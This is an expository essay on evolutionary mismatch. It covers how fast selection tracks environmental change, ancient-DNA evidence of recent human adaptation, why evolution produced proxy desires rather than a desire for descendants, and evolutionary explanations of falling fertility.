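Whether a population survives such a loss depends on how fast it could otherwise grow. One that would grow by 50% per generation without a lag can only just replace itself with a lag of 4, since 1.5 × 0.67 is about 1. If the optimum moves by 0.2 per generation instead, the lag approaches 8. It passes 4 after about 28 generations, after which the population shrinks. These figures assume that G stays constant, although long selection in one direction can use up genetic variation.

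A smaller G means a longer lag, and a population with no heritable variation cannot follow even the slowest change. Lloyd and colleagues give the example of RuBisCO, the enzyme that plants and many microbes use to capture carbon. It evolved when the air contained almost no oxygen, which reacts with it in a harmful way. The enzyme still has this fault after more than two billion years of oxygen in the air, so a lack of time is evidently not the reason. Organisms have evolved other ways to limit the damage.

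### How fast one gene can spread

Suppose instead that adaptation depends on a single new variant, each copy of which raises fitness by a fraction s. By the rule for the plants' shares, the ratio of favoured copies to other copies grows by a factor of 1 + s per generation. In a population of N people, who have two copies of each gene, a new mutation starts at a ratio of about 1 to 2N. It has almost taken over when the ratio is 2N to 1. The ratio must therefore grow by a factor of (2N)², which takes about

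(2/s)·ln(2N)

generations. With a 1% advantage and a population of 10,000, this comes to 200 × 9.9, or roughly 2,000 generations. At 28 years per generation, that is some 55,000 years, and it applies only to the one such mutation in fifty that chance does not eliminate early on.

A variant that is already fairly common can spread in much less time than a new mutation. About 357 generations have passed in the 10,000 years since farming began, enough for a 1% advantage to multiply the ratio of the variant to its alternative by about 35. A variant that started at 5% would reach 65%, and one that started at 1% would reach 26%, but a new mutation would still be below 0.2%. Recent adaptation at this strength of selection must therefore have relied mostly on variants that people already carried, whether for other reasons or for no reason.

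### The last ten thousand years

Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning. Many people whose ancestors kept dairy animals never lose it. Lloyd and colleagues report that this lifelong ability evolved at least twice, in Europe and in Africa, through different mutations. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, cite a comparison of cultures which found that dairy farming spread before the genes for digesting lactose did. Some early farmers therefore had milk that most adults could not fully digest, and selection for digesting it began only after people had the milk.

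For a long time lactase persistence, as geneticists call this ability, was one of few well-documented cases of recent human adaptation. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, have added hundreds. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. A variant may become more common without selection, because people who carry it have moved in. The researchers therefore tested whether the date at which a person lived helped to predict the variants they carried, after accounting for their genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample.

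They found 479 places in the genome where they estimated the probability of selection to be above 99%. Outside a group of immune genes on chromosome 6, the median strength of selection was 0.86% per generation, close to the 1% in the example above, and the strongest was 4.3%. Earlier studies had reported 38 places outside that group, but only 18 of them passed the new test. Most of the other 20 seem to have been effects of migration and population mixing, so the list may well change again.

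Some of the histories show how closely selection follows current conditions. A variant of the gene *TYK2* rose from almost none to about 9% of copies between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to about 3%. People with two copies of the variant are highly vulnerable to tuberculosis, but this later harm did not slow its earlier rise. Akbari and colleagues suggest that different diseases were common at different times, so the variant may have helped against an earlier one.

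A gene variant can be useful in an environment that played no part in its spread. People with two copies of a variant of *CCR5* are completely resistant to HIV-1, which did not infect humans until the twentieth century. But the variant rose from about 2% to 8% between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, so its spread must have had some other cause, possibly plague, and its use against HIV is a coincidence.

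The evidence on behaviour is less clear. Variants with strong evidence of selection contribute about 5.7 times as much to inherited differences in blood, immune and inflammatory traits as comparable variants picked at random. The figure is 0.99 for psychiatric and neurological traits and 1.23 for behavioural traits, the latter with a margin of error that includes 1, which would mean no difference. By this test, selection acted mainly on defences against disease and was not detectably concentrated on the mind or behaviour.

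A trait can also evolve through shifts in very many genes, each too small to stand out. Akbari and colleagues therefore combined the variants that predict a trait today into a single score and tracked it over time. Over ten thousand years, the score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation and the score for schizophrenia by about three-quarters of one, while scores for cognitive performance rose. The researchers warn against taking these results as evidence of selection on the traits themselves, because the scores are based on data from modern industrial societies, and the same genes may have had different effects in a Bronze Age village.

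Human minds may have changed since the Pleistocene, but there is no direct evidence yet that any particular human desire has changed.

According to the philosopher David Buller, a critic of evolutionary psychology, its proponents argue that complex mental adaptations take so long to evolve that people are unlikely to have developed any for farming, let alone for industrial life. Laland and Brown object that nobody knows the genetic basis of these supposed adaptations, that traits affected by many genes can evolve quickly, and that a small genetic change can have a large effect.

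Distinguishing between adjusting an existing mechanism and building a new one resolves part of this dispute. Selection could make people less fond of fat fairly quickly if some people already like it less for genetic reasons, but it would probably need far longer to produce a sense that detects clogged arteries. Evidence that existing traits can shift by a standard deviation therefore does little to show that new mental mechanisms have appeared since farming began.

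### Surroundings that people build

Laland and Brown have a more basic objection to the idea of a Stone Age mind in a modern world: humans made the modern world largely to suit themselves. Biologists call this niche construction. Earthworms, for example, still have bodies suited to life in water, but they survive on land because their burrowing changes the soil so that they can draw water from it. People likewise use fire and clothes to keep their skin at a temperature their bodies can cope with, even in the Arctic. Judging by climate alone would therefore greatly exaggerate how much their environment had changed.

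When people cause a new problem, they can often fix it faster than selection could. Measles, smallpox and typhoid thrived in crowded towns, and people eventually responded with sewers, clean water and vaccines. Close work in childhood makes some people short-sighted, and glasses remove most of the harm. Laland and Brown argue that selection takes over when people have no cultural solution. For example, West African yam farmers cleared forest, which left standing water where mosquitoes bred. Malaria increased, and the sickle-cell gene became more common among these farmers than among related peoples who farmed differently.

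Laland and Brown also think that selection works quickly. In a review of 63 studies of natural selection in 62 species, the median selection gradient was 0.16, which they calculate is enough to move a trait by one standard deviation in 25 generations. Ancient DNA suggests a slower pace over long periods. The body-fat score took about 357 generations to move by one standard deviation, roughly 14 times as long, and its change was one of the larger ones. The two scales are not quite the same, and the optimal amount of body fat may not have moved any further. Still, a rate measured over a few years doesn't reliably predict how far a trait will move in ten thousand years.

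Laland and Brown's main evidence that modern behaviour is mostly adaptive is that human numbers grew rapidly after people took up farming. They find it puzzling that people should thrive as soon as they left the environment they were adapted to. But population growth depends on everything that affects survival and reproduction, so it cannot show that a particular adaptation still works. Suppose farming raises the number of surviving children per couple from 2 to 3, while a craving that used to be useful now lowers it by 0.2. Couples have 2.8 surviving children and the population grows by 40% per generation, despite the mismatch. Laland and Brown accept that the taste for sugar, salt and fat is an example of lag, but consider such cases exceptions.

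Niche construction can widen a mismatch as well as reduce one, because people build what they find comfortable, convenient or pleasant, whether or not it helps them reproduce. Warmth and clean water are pleasant and usually still help. A sweet shop also pleases its customers, but the better its owner understands their tastes, the less the food may resemble anything that helped their ancestors.

### Which changes are too fast

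The table applies the formula for a single jump in the optimum to three periods, again with 28 years per generation. The middle column uses the earlier figures, with 2.5% of the gap closing each generation. In the last column, selection is 20 times weaker (w² + P is 400, with the same G), so only 0.125% of the gap closes each generation.

| Time since the change | Gap closed under stronger selection | Gap closed under weaker selection |
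|---|---|---|
| 60 years (2 generations) | 5% | 0.2% |
| 250 years (9 generations) | 20% | 1% |
| 10,000 years (357 generations) | over 99.9% | 36% |

Changes from the past two or three centuries, such as factory work, cheap sugar and artificial light, are too recent for selection to have closed more than a small part of the gap in either case. Selection on single genes is only slightly faster. A variant with a 4.3% advantage, the largest that Akbari and colleagues found outside the immune group, would rise from a frequency of 10% to only about 14% in nine generations.

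Farming began about ten thousand years ago. That is long enough for a trait to adapt fully if selection on it is fairly strong and people already differ in the relevant genes, but not if selection is weak or the adaptation needs a new mechanism. So the fourth step of the argument, that the conditions of human life have changed faster than selection responds, has to be checked trait by trait for changes that began with farming, though it holds for industrial life.

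Very strong selection could still change a population within a few centuries. A variant that raised reproduction by half would rise in frequency from 1% to about 28% in nine generations. Few new conditions make that much difference to how many children people have, though contraception might.

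## Why evolution gave us desires for other things than reproduction

People want food, sex, friends and status for their own sake. These are proxy motives, meaning desires for things that were correlated with reproduction in the past. Selection has had too little time to adjust them to industrial life. This would not matter if people wanted only to leave descendants, because they could change their behaviour as soon as they learned about contraception or cheap sugar.

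### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, distinguish organisms that maximise fitness from organisms that execute adaptations. A fitness maximiser would work out which action leaves the most descendants in each situation. An adaptation executer carries out responses that helped its ancestors reproduce, whether or not they still help. They argue that real organisms are adaptation executers because natural selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation" (quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*).

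Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, took up the distinction in 2007. Yudkowsky and Grognor illustrate it with taste buds in *Adaptation Executors*. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Tastes don't change this way, because they evolved when calories were harder to get than vitamins.

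Yudkowsky distinguishes a taste's cause, shape and consequence. The cause of the taste for sugar is a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. Its shape is the sensor they passed on, which is connected to the brain's reward circuits. Its consequence today may be that someone eats enough chocolate to become ill. Only the sensor and its connections are in the person's body, and neither refers to children.

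An animal that executes adaptations responds differently to new information from one that maximises its fitness. People who learn that a drink contains no energy usually still enjoy its sweetness, whereas a fitness maximiser would lose interest in it unless it was thirsty. Some critics think the contrast is false, because an animal might maximise its fitness by executing adaptations, just as a chess program can be said to try to win by executing instructions. The two descriptions do often fit equally well in the environment that shaped the animal.

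Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes the motives evolution gave humans as "a thousand shards of desire". Selection has a single criterion, reproductive success, but people love sugar, their children, sex, status, music and learning, and pursue them even when doing so doesn't help them reproduce.

### Why no single wish for descendants evolved

Suppose half of an ancestral population likes sweet food for its own sake, and the other half wants it only as a means to having descendants. If the only sweet food is ripe fruit, both groups eat it and have the same number of children. The two groups would behave differently in a sweet shop, but selection does not act on responses to conditions that have never occurred.

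This explains why selection did not favour the more reliable motive, but if the two motives worked equally well, selection did not favour the proxy motive either. Two further questions are which motive mutation was more likely to produce and whether the two really did work equally well.

Wanting descendants is useful only to a creature that knows how to produce them. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of an animal that eats sugary food in the autumn, stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. The animal would have to understand this whole chain to choose the food for the sake of having young, whereas if it simply likes sugary food, it only has to find some. According to the essay, nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

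An animal could in principle be born with the concept of reproduction and the knowledge of what it requires. It would not even need hunger. If it wanted only offspring and knew that starving animals have none, it would eat. The question is whether mutation and selection could have built in so much knowledge.

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) estimate that the basic grammar of a language fits into a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands and would probably still guide people less well than their tastes do. A small mutation can make meat slightly more attractive, and selection can keep or discard that mutation depending on how the animals fare, but an innate understanding of vitamin A would take many changes that worked together.

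Desires also evolved before the ability to reason about distant consequences. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that the brain's reward centres lie in ancient structures. Electrically stimulating one part of the hypothalamus makes an animal eat, and stimulating another part suppresses eating. The frontal lobes, which handle much of human decision making, expanded more recently. When our ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used this ability to satisfy the strong desires they already had. According to *Thou Art Godshatter*, this was a far simpler change than rebuilding the mind around one goal.

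Reasoning alone may not be enough to guide behaviour. Robson describes an experiment by Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues in which people chose cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains with occasional moderate losses, and came out ahead on average. The other two gave larger gains but occasional very large losses, and came out behind. Healthy people began to favour the good decks before they knew why, and changes in their skin showed that they were reacting to the bad ones. People with damage to one region at the front of the brain had no such reaction, and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were worse. The damage may have affected more than their emotions, but knowing the consequences did not seem to be enough to change what they did.

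### Learning from food instead of from children

Even a creature that cared only about offspring would have trouble learning what produces them, because it has so few. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, an average of 5/3. Option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise, an average of 4/3. An individual tries each option once and then commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie.

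B gives more than A in one case out of nine, and the two tie in four out of nine. Counting half of the ties, the individual therefore commits to the worse option with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. An individual born preferring A never makes this mistake.

The experimenters average about 1.56 offspring from their final choice, compared with 1.67 for those born preferring A. If the two types start out equally common, after 50 generations there will be about three experimenters for every hundred born preferring A. More trials are not a practical solution, because an individual who tried each option ten times would still choose wrongly about 6% of the time, and by then would have had 30 offspring on average.

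Food gives much faster feedback than reproduction, because a bird can sample food many times a day but may raise chicks only once a year. Robson mentions an experiment in which great tits chose between two options that yielded food with different, unknown probabilities. The birds gave up some immediate food to explore, and came within 5% of the best possible total.

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) gives a general result about utility functions, which assign a number to how much an individual values each outcome. Suppose an individual repeatedly chooses between two sources of food without knowing how much each tends to provide. If it values each amount of food according to the rate at which that amount leads to offspring, a simple rule of thumb will lead it to the better source, even if it has no beliefs about probabilities. With enough repetitions, no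 rule could do better, and any rule that does as well for every possible pair of sources must choose as if it used the same utility function.

Evolution could still have given us fixed habits instead of desires. Robson and Robalino answer that local conditions change too quickly for that. Suppose a forager's offspring are proportional to √fruit + √meat, so that some of each is better than a lot of one (the numbers are invented). This year, working full time would bring in 0.8 units of fruit or 0.2 of meat. The best split is 80% of the time on fruit and 20% on meat, which gives √0.64 + √0.04 = 1. Next year the two yields are reversed. A forager who keeps the same split out of fixed habit now gets 0.16 units of each food, for a total of √0.16 + √0.16 = 0.8. A forager who has an appetite for both foods and can see which is plentiful spends 80% of the time on meat instead, and gets 1 again.

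Desires also require less information than a list of rules. An animal that may have to choose between any two of 100 foods would need 4,950 rules, one for each pair. It could instead use 100 values, one for each food, and a single rule to choose the higher one. Robson compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not calculate to the end of most games, so it scored each piece and position instead. The programmers could base those scores on many complete games, just as an inherited taste reflects the lives of many ancestors.

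How strong should an inherited preference be? Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, answer this for a person choosing an amount x of something, say fat. Fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best amount, which nobody knows exactly. Past selection gives one estimate, s, and the person's own observations give another, t. The best guess is a weighted average:

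x = λs + (1 − λ)t

where λ measures how precise the ancestral estimate is relative to the person's own. The person does not know s, but will choose this x anyway if her utility is

U = y − (λ/(1 − λ))·(x − s)²

where y is her number of offspring. She wants offspring, but she also wants to eat about as much fat as was good for her ancestors, regardless of its effects.

Suppose s is 10, t is 5 and the ancestral estimate is four times as precise, so λ is 0.8. She will eat 9 units, which is the best choice given both estimates. Now suppose food has become plentiful and 5 is the best amount. Her own estimate is exactly right, but she still eats 9 because the second term is part of what she wants. Giving her better information about the world isn't enough to correct this.

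Rayo and Robson give the example of hikers on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. People seldom have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so a strong inherited fear works well. But they often have good reasons to cross a river, and some rivers are safer to cross than others, so selection left more of that decision to their judgement.

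These models show which preferences would have served our ancestors well, but they don't show that selection produced those preferences. They assume that selection chooses the best available utility function, and Birch's analysis of maximisation gives reasons to doubt that it always does. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant ideas from other evolutionary research, and that taking those ideas seriously leads to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. The point about small samples is more secure than the rest, because the problem would affect any creature that tried to learn from its own few offspring.

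### Pleasures that correct mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels ask when an animal should enjoy eating in itself, if what counts is surviving to reproduce. In their model, an animal can eat something or leave it. It will survive to reproduce with probability p if it eats and q if it does not. It sees imperfect signs of each probability and uses the same rule to turn them into estimates. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to the animal, and the act of eating is worth y. If δ is its estimate of p − q, it eats when

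y + δ > 0

The best value of y is the one for which

E(p − q | δ = −y) = 0

The animal should be undecided exactly when eating and not eating are in fact equally good on average. If its estimates are already right in such cases, y is zero, and it will eat when it should without enjoying it.

In one example, an animal's chance of surviving to reproduce is p if it eats some food and q if it doesn't. The animal knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1, so on average it overestimates its chances without the food. When it judges the two options to be equal, p is 1/2 on average, so eating is better by an average of 1/6. The best value of y, the pleasure it takes in eating, is 1/3. An animal with this much pleasure survives to reproduce about 52.5% of the time, compared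 with 50% for one that takes no pleasure in eating and 55.6% for one with perfect knowledge.

The pleasure of eating compensates for an animal's error about how valuable eating is, in cases where the animal is close to undecided, so it does not measure that value. People need not enjoy an act if they understand its consequences, so if they like sex and know that courtship leads to it, they need not enjoy courtship. An urge can be almost irresistible where people rarely have good reasons to override it, as with blinking or with coughing after swallowing water the wrong way.

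The result depends on the animal using one rule for all its estimates. If selection could give the animal an accurate rule for every situation, the animal would not need the pleasure. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any brain has far fewer rules than situations to apply them to. Selection might also reduce errors in other ways. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* suggests that selection may have shaped several parts of human decision making, not only what people want.

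The model also explains some inner conflict without any mismatch. Most people find cashews harder to resist on the table than in the cupboard. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that ancestors could learn from experience whether a hunting trip was worthwhile, but several years of plenty were poor evidence that famine would not come next year. They therefore benefited from feeling worse about passing up food in front of them than about not going to look for it. So a conflict between a desire and someone's better judgement doesn't show that the desire has stopped being useful.

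### The taste for sweet and fatty food

The taste for sweet and fatty foods is a mismatch only if calories were often scarce in the past, such foods were good sources of them, and people with genes for liking these foods had more surviving children. The taste must also lower reproduction today, a condition that popular accounts often skip. Obesity and diabetes harm people's health, but much of that harm comes after they have had their children.

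Feeding trials, in which volunteers eat as much as they like of one diet and then of another, can show whether ultra-processed foods, such as packaged snacks and soft drinks, lead people to eat more. But these foods tend to be softer than home cooking, faster to eat and higher in calories per mouthful, so a difference in intake would not by itself point to an evolved taste for sugar and fat. A trial of a few weeks also cannot show what the volunteers' ancestors ate, or how the diet affects the number of children people have.

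The bolder "thrifty genes" hypothesis is that past famines favoured genes for storing fat, and that these genes now make people obese. But strong selection over a long period should have given the genes to everybody. By the earlier calculation, even a new variant with a 1% advantage would spread to everybody in only about 55,000 years, and our species is several times older than that. Genes that everybody has cannot explain why some people become obese while their neighbours stay thin.

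A defender might reply that serious famines began only with farming, so the genes have not had time to spread to everyone. If so, we would expect the genetic score for body fat to have risen after farming began. In ancient DNA it fell, though such scores are weak evidence. The evolutionary explanation for our taste for sugar does not depend on this dispute, because nearly everyone has that taste and the explanation does not need to account for differences between people.

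### Why not a desire for grandchildren?

Our ancestors had no concept of genes, but they could recognise their grandchildren and want more of them. The number of surviving grandchildren is a close guide to fitness, yet the desire for more grandchildren does not dominate most people's lives. Someone may feel happier imagining two grandchildren than none, but no happier imagining a hundred than two. Comfort, curiosity and friendship probably influence them more on an ordinary day than this desire does.

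People do want children and grandchildren, and often love them intensely. This fits Rayo and Robson's model, in which offspring are one of the things a person wants. In the model, a direct desire for offspring should have less weight when people's own information is less reliable, which could explain why the wish might be weak. But loving existing grandchildren is different from wanting as many as possible, and the question here is about the second.

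Another reply is that grandchildren are born after most of the decisions that affect their number. At 28 years per generation, they are born on average 56 years after the grandparent. A young person who wanted grandchildren above all would have to guess how each meal, quarrel and friendship might affect their number decades later. Such a person would make many of the mistakes that Samuelson and Swinkels describe, and would benefit from also wanting food and friends.

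A desire to reproduce may also have added little by the time people could form it. Suppose the older desires already gave people 98% of the grandchildren they could have had. Perfect planning would then raise the number by only about 2%. If the time and errors involved in planning lowered it by 3%, selection would act against planning. These numbers are invented, but they show that a goal can closely match fitness yet give little advantage to those who pursue it. The advantage would be larger now that contraception lets people have sex without having children.

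Finally, there may be no simple genetic change that strengthens a desire for grandchildren. Genes build taste receptors fairly directly, but a child has to learn what a grandchild is, and the circuits that store the idea may differ from one brain to another. Feelings may evolve more easily when they are attached to a cue. The sexual aversion between people raised together on a kibbutz seems to depend on their shared childhood and not on the concept of a sibling, since they knew they were not related.

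These replies are plausible but hard to test. It would help to know whether, in societies without contraception, people who cared more about having grandchildren had more of them, and whether their children inherited the attitude. The objection shows that people's lack of a concept of genes is only a small part of the explanation, because being able to think of a goal is not enough for selection to make people want it above everything else.

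### Motives, moral feelings and reflective values

Hunger, sexual desire and fear of heights are motives, which pull people towards something or away from it. Many motives are plausibly direct adaptations, because ancestors who had them left more descendants. The term "human values" usually also covers moral feelings, such as guilt and indignation, and reflective values, which are the principles people accept after thinking about them.

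When two adults who grew up in the same children's group on a kibbutz have no sexual interest in each other, the cause is plausibly an adaptation. They might also feel that it would be wrong for two other members of the group to marry. This moral feeling could draw on the same aversion, but it could equally come from what adults taught them. If they think it over, they might decide that the marriage would be acceptable, since the couple are not related and nobody would be harmed. Selection helped to produce the ability to reason this way, but that does not mean that people who reached this particular conclusion had more children.

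*Thou Art Godshatter* lists sugar, sex, the love of learning and the music of Bach together as desires. The case that evolution selected for these desires is much stronger for some than for others. The tongue has receptors for sugar, which supplied energy that our ancestors needed. A love of Bach may come from years of listening and from abilities that evolved for other reasons. Someone who gives up sugar to keep a promise is acting on a value that does not come from their sense of taste.

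## Why people have fewer children than they could

In the early 1960s, women around the world had about five children on average. The average is now a little over two, and in South Korea it has been below one since 2018. Social scientists call this average fertility, but biologists use the word for the ability to conceive. Where few children die, a population needs an average of about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself without immigration.

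Demographers divide the fall in fertility into two transitions, as defined in *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. In the first, a country goes from more than five children per mother to fewer than three. In the second, women who would have had their first child by about age 25 wait until around 30, and fertility often drops below two. Most of Europe went through the first transition between the late nineteenth century and about 1970. The fall is puzzling because living standards rose throughout, and biologists expect animals with more resources to have more young.

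People who say that humans have departed from natural selection's criterion, fitness, may mean that people do not aim at it, that people's behaviour does not maximise it, whatever their aims, or that the species is doing badly by that measure. Each can be true without the others. A bee has no concept of descendants, but its behaviour may still maximise its inclusive fitness, and a species may grow rapidly while most of its members pass up chances to reproduce.

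A low birth rate does not establish any of these claims by itself. Fitness is relative, so a woman with two children where the average is 1.6 has higher fitness than a woman with five where the average is six. Child survival also matters. If two of a mother's five children died, a fall from five births to two may reduce the number of surviving children by only a third.

### Status without more children

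In many traditional societies richer people, especially men, have more children than poorer ones, so a desire for wealth and status is a plausible proxy motive. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining reviewed evidence that in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success and measured ability tend to have fewer children. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, a period of rising fertility. Vining pointed out that sociobiologists, who explain social behaviour by natural selection, mostly cited these generations to support their theory.

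Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, collected data on sex and children from a representative sample of French-Canadian men. Status did not predict how many children the men had, but it accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in their potential fertility, which he estimated from how often they had sex. He concluded that higher-status men would still have more children if it were not for contraception and monogamy.

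This is roughly what we would expect of people who execute adaptations. The men's status was still associated with more sex, as it plausibly was for their ancestors, but the sex no longer led to more children. The 62% applies to an estimate of how many children the men might have had, not to actual births. That estimate holds only if frequent sex would have led to more conceptions for them and their partners would have behaved the same way without contraception.

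The link between status and children also varies more than Vining's review suggests. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* found the pattern he described in Chile, where women past childbearing age had 2.67 children on average and the better-off among them had fewer. But several recent studies have found that men with higher incomes have more children, and in 2018 the demographer Martin Kolk reported the same for younger women.

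Stulp, Sear and Barrett, in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, point out that many evolutionary researchers simply assumed that people in rich countries do not maximise fitness, because fertility is low and many people are childless. These researchers therefore studied such populations less than small-scale societies. The companion paper, *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* (2016), notes that others have cited the negative link between wealth and fertility as evidence that humans are badly adapted to industrial life. That link is weak support for such a general conclusion if wealthier men in some countries have more children.

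A better test is to compare the number of children people have with the number that would leave the most descendants.

### Whether small families pay off later

Having as many children as physically possible is rarely the best way to leave descendants. Suppose that in a poor farming village, each child has a 75% chance of surviving and marrying in a family with four children, 60% in a family with six, and 40% in a family with eight. These families produce an average of 3, 3.6 and 3.2 married children, so having six is best. Biologists call this a trade-off between the quantity and quality of offspring, where quality means a child's own prospects of surviving and reproducing.

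*When fecundity does not equal fitness* found evidence of this trade-off in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland. The clergy had a legal duty to record births and deaths, and few people moved away, so the researchers could count each woman's children and grandchildren. The records end before modern health care and higher living standards.

Parents in a rich country might have two children to give each a better start. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports that many evolutionary demographers have argued that low fertility may be adaptive for this reason. But nearly every child there survives, so for two children to produce as many grandchildren as four, each of the two would need to have twice as many children as each of the four. Advantages such as a degree or a deposit on a house rarely make that much difference to how many children someone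 has.

In 1995 Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues tested whether men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, who had fewer children would later have more descendants, and found that they did not. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) cite this work in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* as evidence that modern fertility does not maximise fitness.

Low fertility could still be adaptive if its benefit comes after the grandchildren's generation. Perhaps a small, wealthy family is likelier to survive a future famine or war, and several theorists have built models to see whether low fertility could be adaptive in the long run. The benefit would have to be large, because the larger family's lead keeps growing. If one family line has two surviving children per couple and another has three, after five generations the second has 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as many descendants. Members of the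 first line would then have to survive a disaster at about 7.6 times the rate of the second's for the two lines to end up with equal numbers.

Waiting to have children also reduces how many descendants people leave. If every couple in a family line has three surviving children at 25, the line grows about 17-fold in 175 years, compared with about 7.6-fold if they have them at 35.

Small families can be a fairly safe way to have some descendants. In Finland, the risk that a mother would fail to reproduce successfully stayed low through both transitions. But a low risk of leaving no descendants does not mean that a family leaves as many as it could. This safety would count as bet-hedging only if it raised long-run growth enough to make up for the smaller families. The Albuquerque result shows no sign of that over the generations it covers.

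There is good evidence that the Albuquerque men had fewer children than would have maximised their fitness, but it doesn't follow that this is true of people everywhere. Testing it in any other population requires counting grandchildren.

### Why fertility fell

Contraception is the most familiar explanation. If selection relied on the desire for sex to produce children, a pill that prevents conception would let people satisfy that desire without having children. Contraception makes it easier to have a small family, but modern methods cannot have started the decline in birth rates. Kaplan and colleagues date the first detectable falls to between 1880 and 1920 in most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, and to the early nineteenth century in France. The contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Couples must already have had some way to limit births and a reason to do so.

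Kaplan and colleagues argue that people have fewer children than they could because of what parents invest in each child. They think that humans evolved to live by skilled hunting and gathering, which takes many years to learn. Chimpanzees can feed themselves from about age six, but hunter-gatherer children eat more than they produce until late adolescence or early adulthood. Selection would therefore have favoured parents who noticed how valuable skill was in their surroundings and adjusted their investment to match.

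In one theory, the number of children a family can raise is its income divided by what it invests in each child. A family that has an income of 12 units and invests 2 in each child can raise six. If its income doubles to 24, but each child now needs 12 units for school, university and a room of their own, it can raise only two. A richer family can therefore have fewer children, even though it spends twice as much on them in total.

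Among foragers, the body helped keep decisions about children in line with fitness. Almost all wealth was food, and a well-fed mother who stopped breastfeeding sooner would conceive again sooner, so extra resources led more or less automatically to extra children. Money does not trigger ovulation, so once a woman has enough to eat, further income affects births only through what the couple decide. Kaplan and colleagues argue that parents now keep investing in education and possessions well past the point that would maximise their fitness.

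The drop in fertility below replacement may be due mainly to delay. People spend longer in education and take longer to choose a partner, and some can then no longer have as many children as they wanted. Effective birth control also prevents most births beyond the intended number. Suppose every couple wants two children. If 20% have one fewer and 30% have one more, the average is 2.1. If 30% have one fewer and only 5% have one more, the average falls to 1.75, even though every couple still wants two.

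Data from a national survey and from the Albuquerque men supported many of the theory's predictions. Kaplan and colleagues do not consider this a decisive test, because they ran some of the analyses before working out the hypotheses.

People copy one another, and a habit can spread by copying even if it reduces reproduction. This helps explain why small families became normal among people with very different incomes, which neither contraception nor the cost of children explains. Suppose 10% of a population favours small families and has two children per couple, while the rest have four. If all children adopted their parents' preference, the share favouring small families would fall to about 5% in the next generation. But if a quarter of the children from large families adopt the small-family norm from teachers, friends or magazines, the share rises to 29%. In the Price equation, the covariance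 between favouring small families and reproduction is negative, but the transmission term is positive and five times as large.

The people whom others copy may also have changed. In a village, much of the advice a young woman hears comes from her mother, aunts and grandmother, whose inclusive fitness rises if she has children. In a city, she mostly talks to unrelated people, who have no such stake. Relatives also help with childcare. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* describes how modernisation breaks up these family networks, while children stop doing productive work that would pay for part of their upkeep. Low fertility then shrinks the networks further, because people with few aunts and uncles have fewer potential helpers when they become parents.

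These explanations can be compatible, since they may apply to different stages of the decline. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, sorts the evolutionary hypotheses by whether they explain how low fertility began, how it spread or what keeps it in place. Investment in children may explain how it began, as may the related idea that parents limited the number of heirs to avoid dividing their wealth too far. Copying is a better explanation for the spread. The loss of relatives' help and advice could both speed up the decline and make it hard to reverse.

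The contraception and investment hypotheses both imply that low fertility fails to maximise fitness, but they attribute it to different evolved responses. According to the contraception hypothesis, people still desire sex, but it no longer leads to births. According to the investment hypothesis, parental care, which is much more closely tied to reproduction than the desire for sex is, leads parents to put so much into each child that they have few.

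### Did foragers do the same?

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala argues that people have always limited their families, if necessary by killing or neglecting newborns. He is objecting to stories about contraception, which usually assume that sex reliably led to children until recently. His examples come from David Lancy's *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about one child in five. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed each family three children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study ended in infanticide.

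Sotala concludes that wanting sex was never enough to raise children. A baby needs years of care, so parents must also have wanted children and wanted to look after them. He thinks selection gave humans many desires and a way of weighing them against one another according to circumstances. Foragers want fewer children than farmers do because they have to carry them from camp to camp and feed them into their teens, whereas farmers can put children to work. He cites Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is making modern people more like foragers. If so, this evolved weighing would be expected to produce small families.

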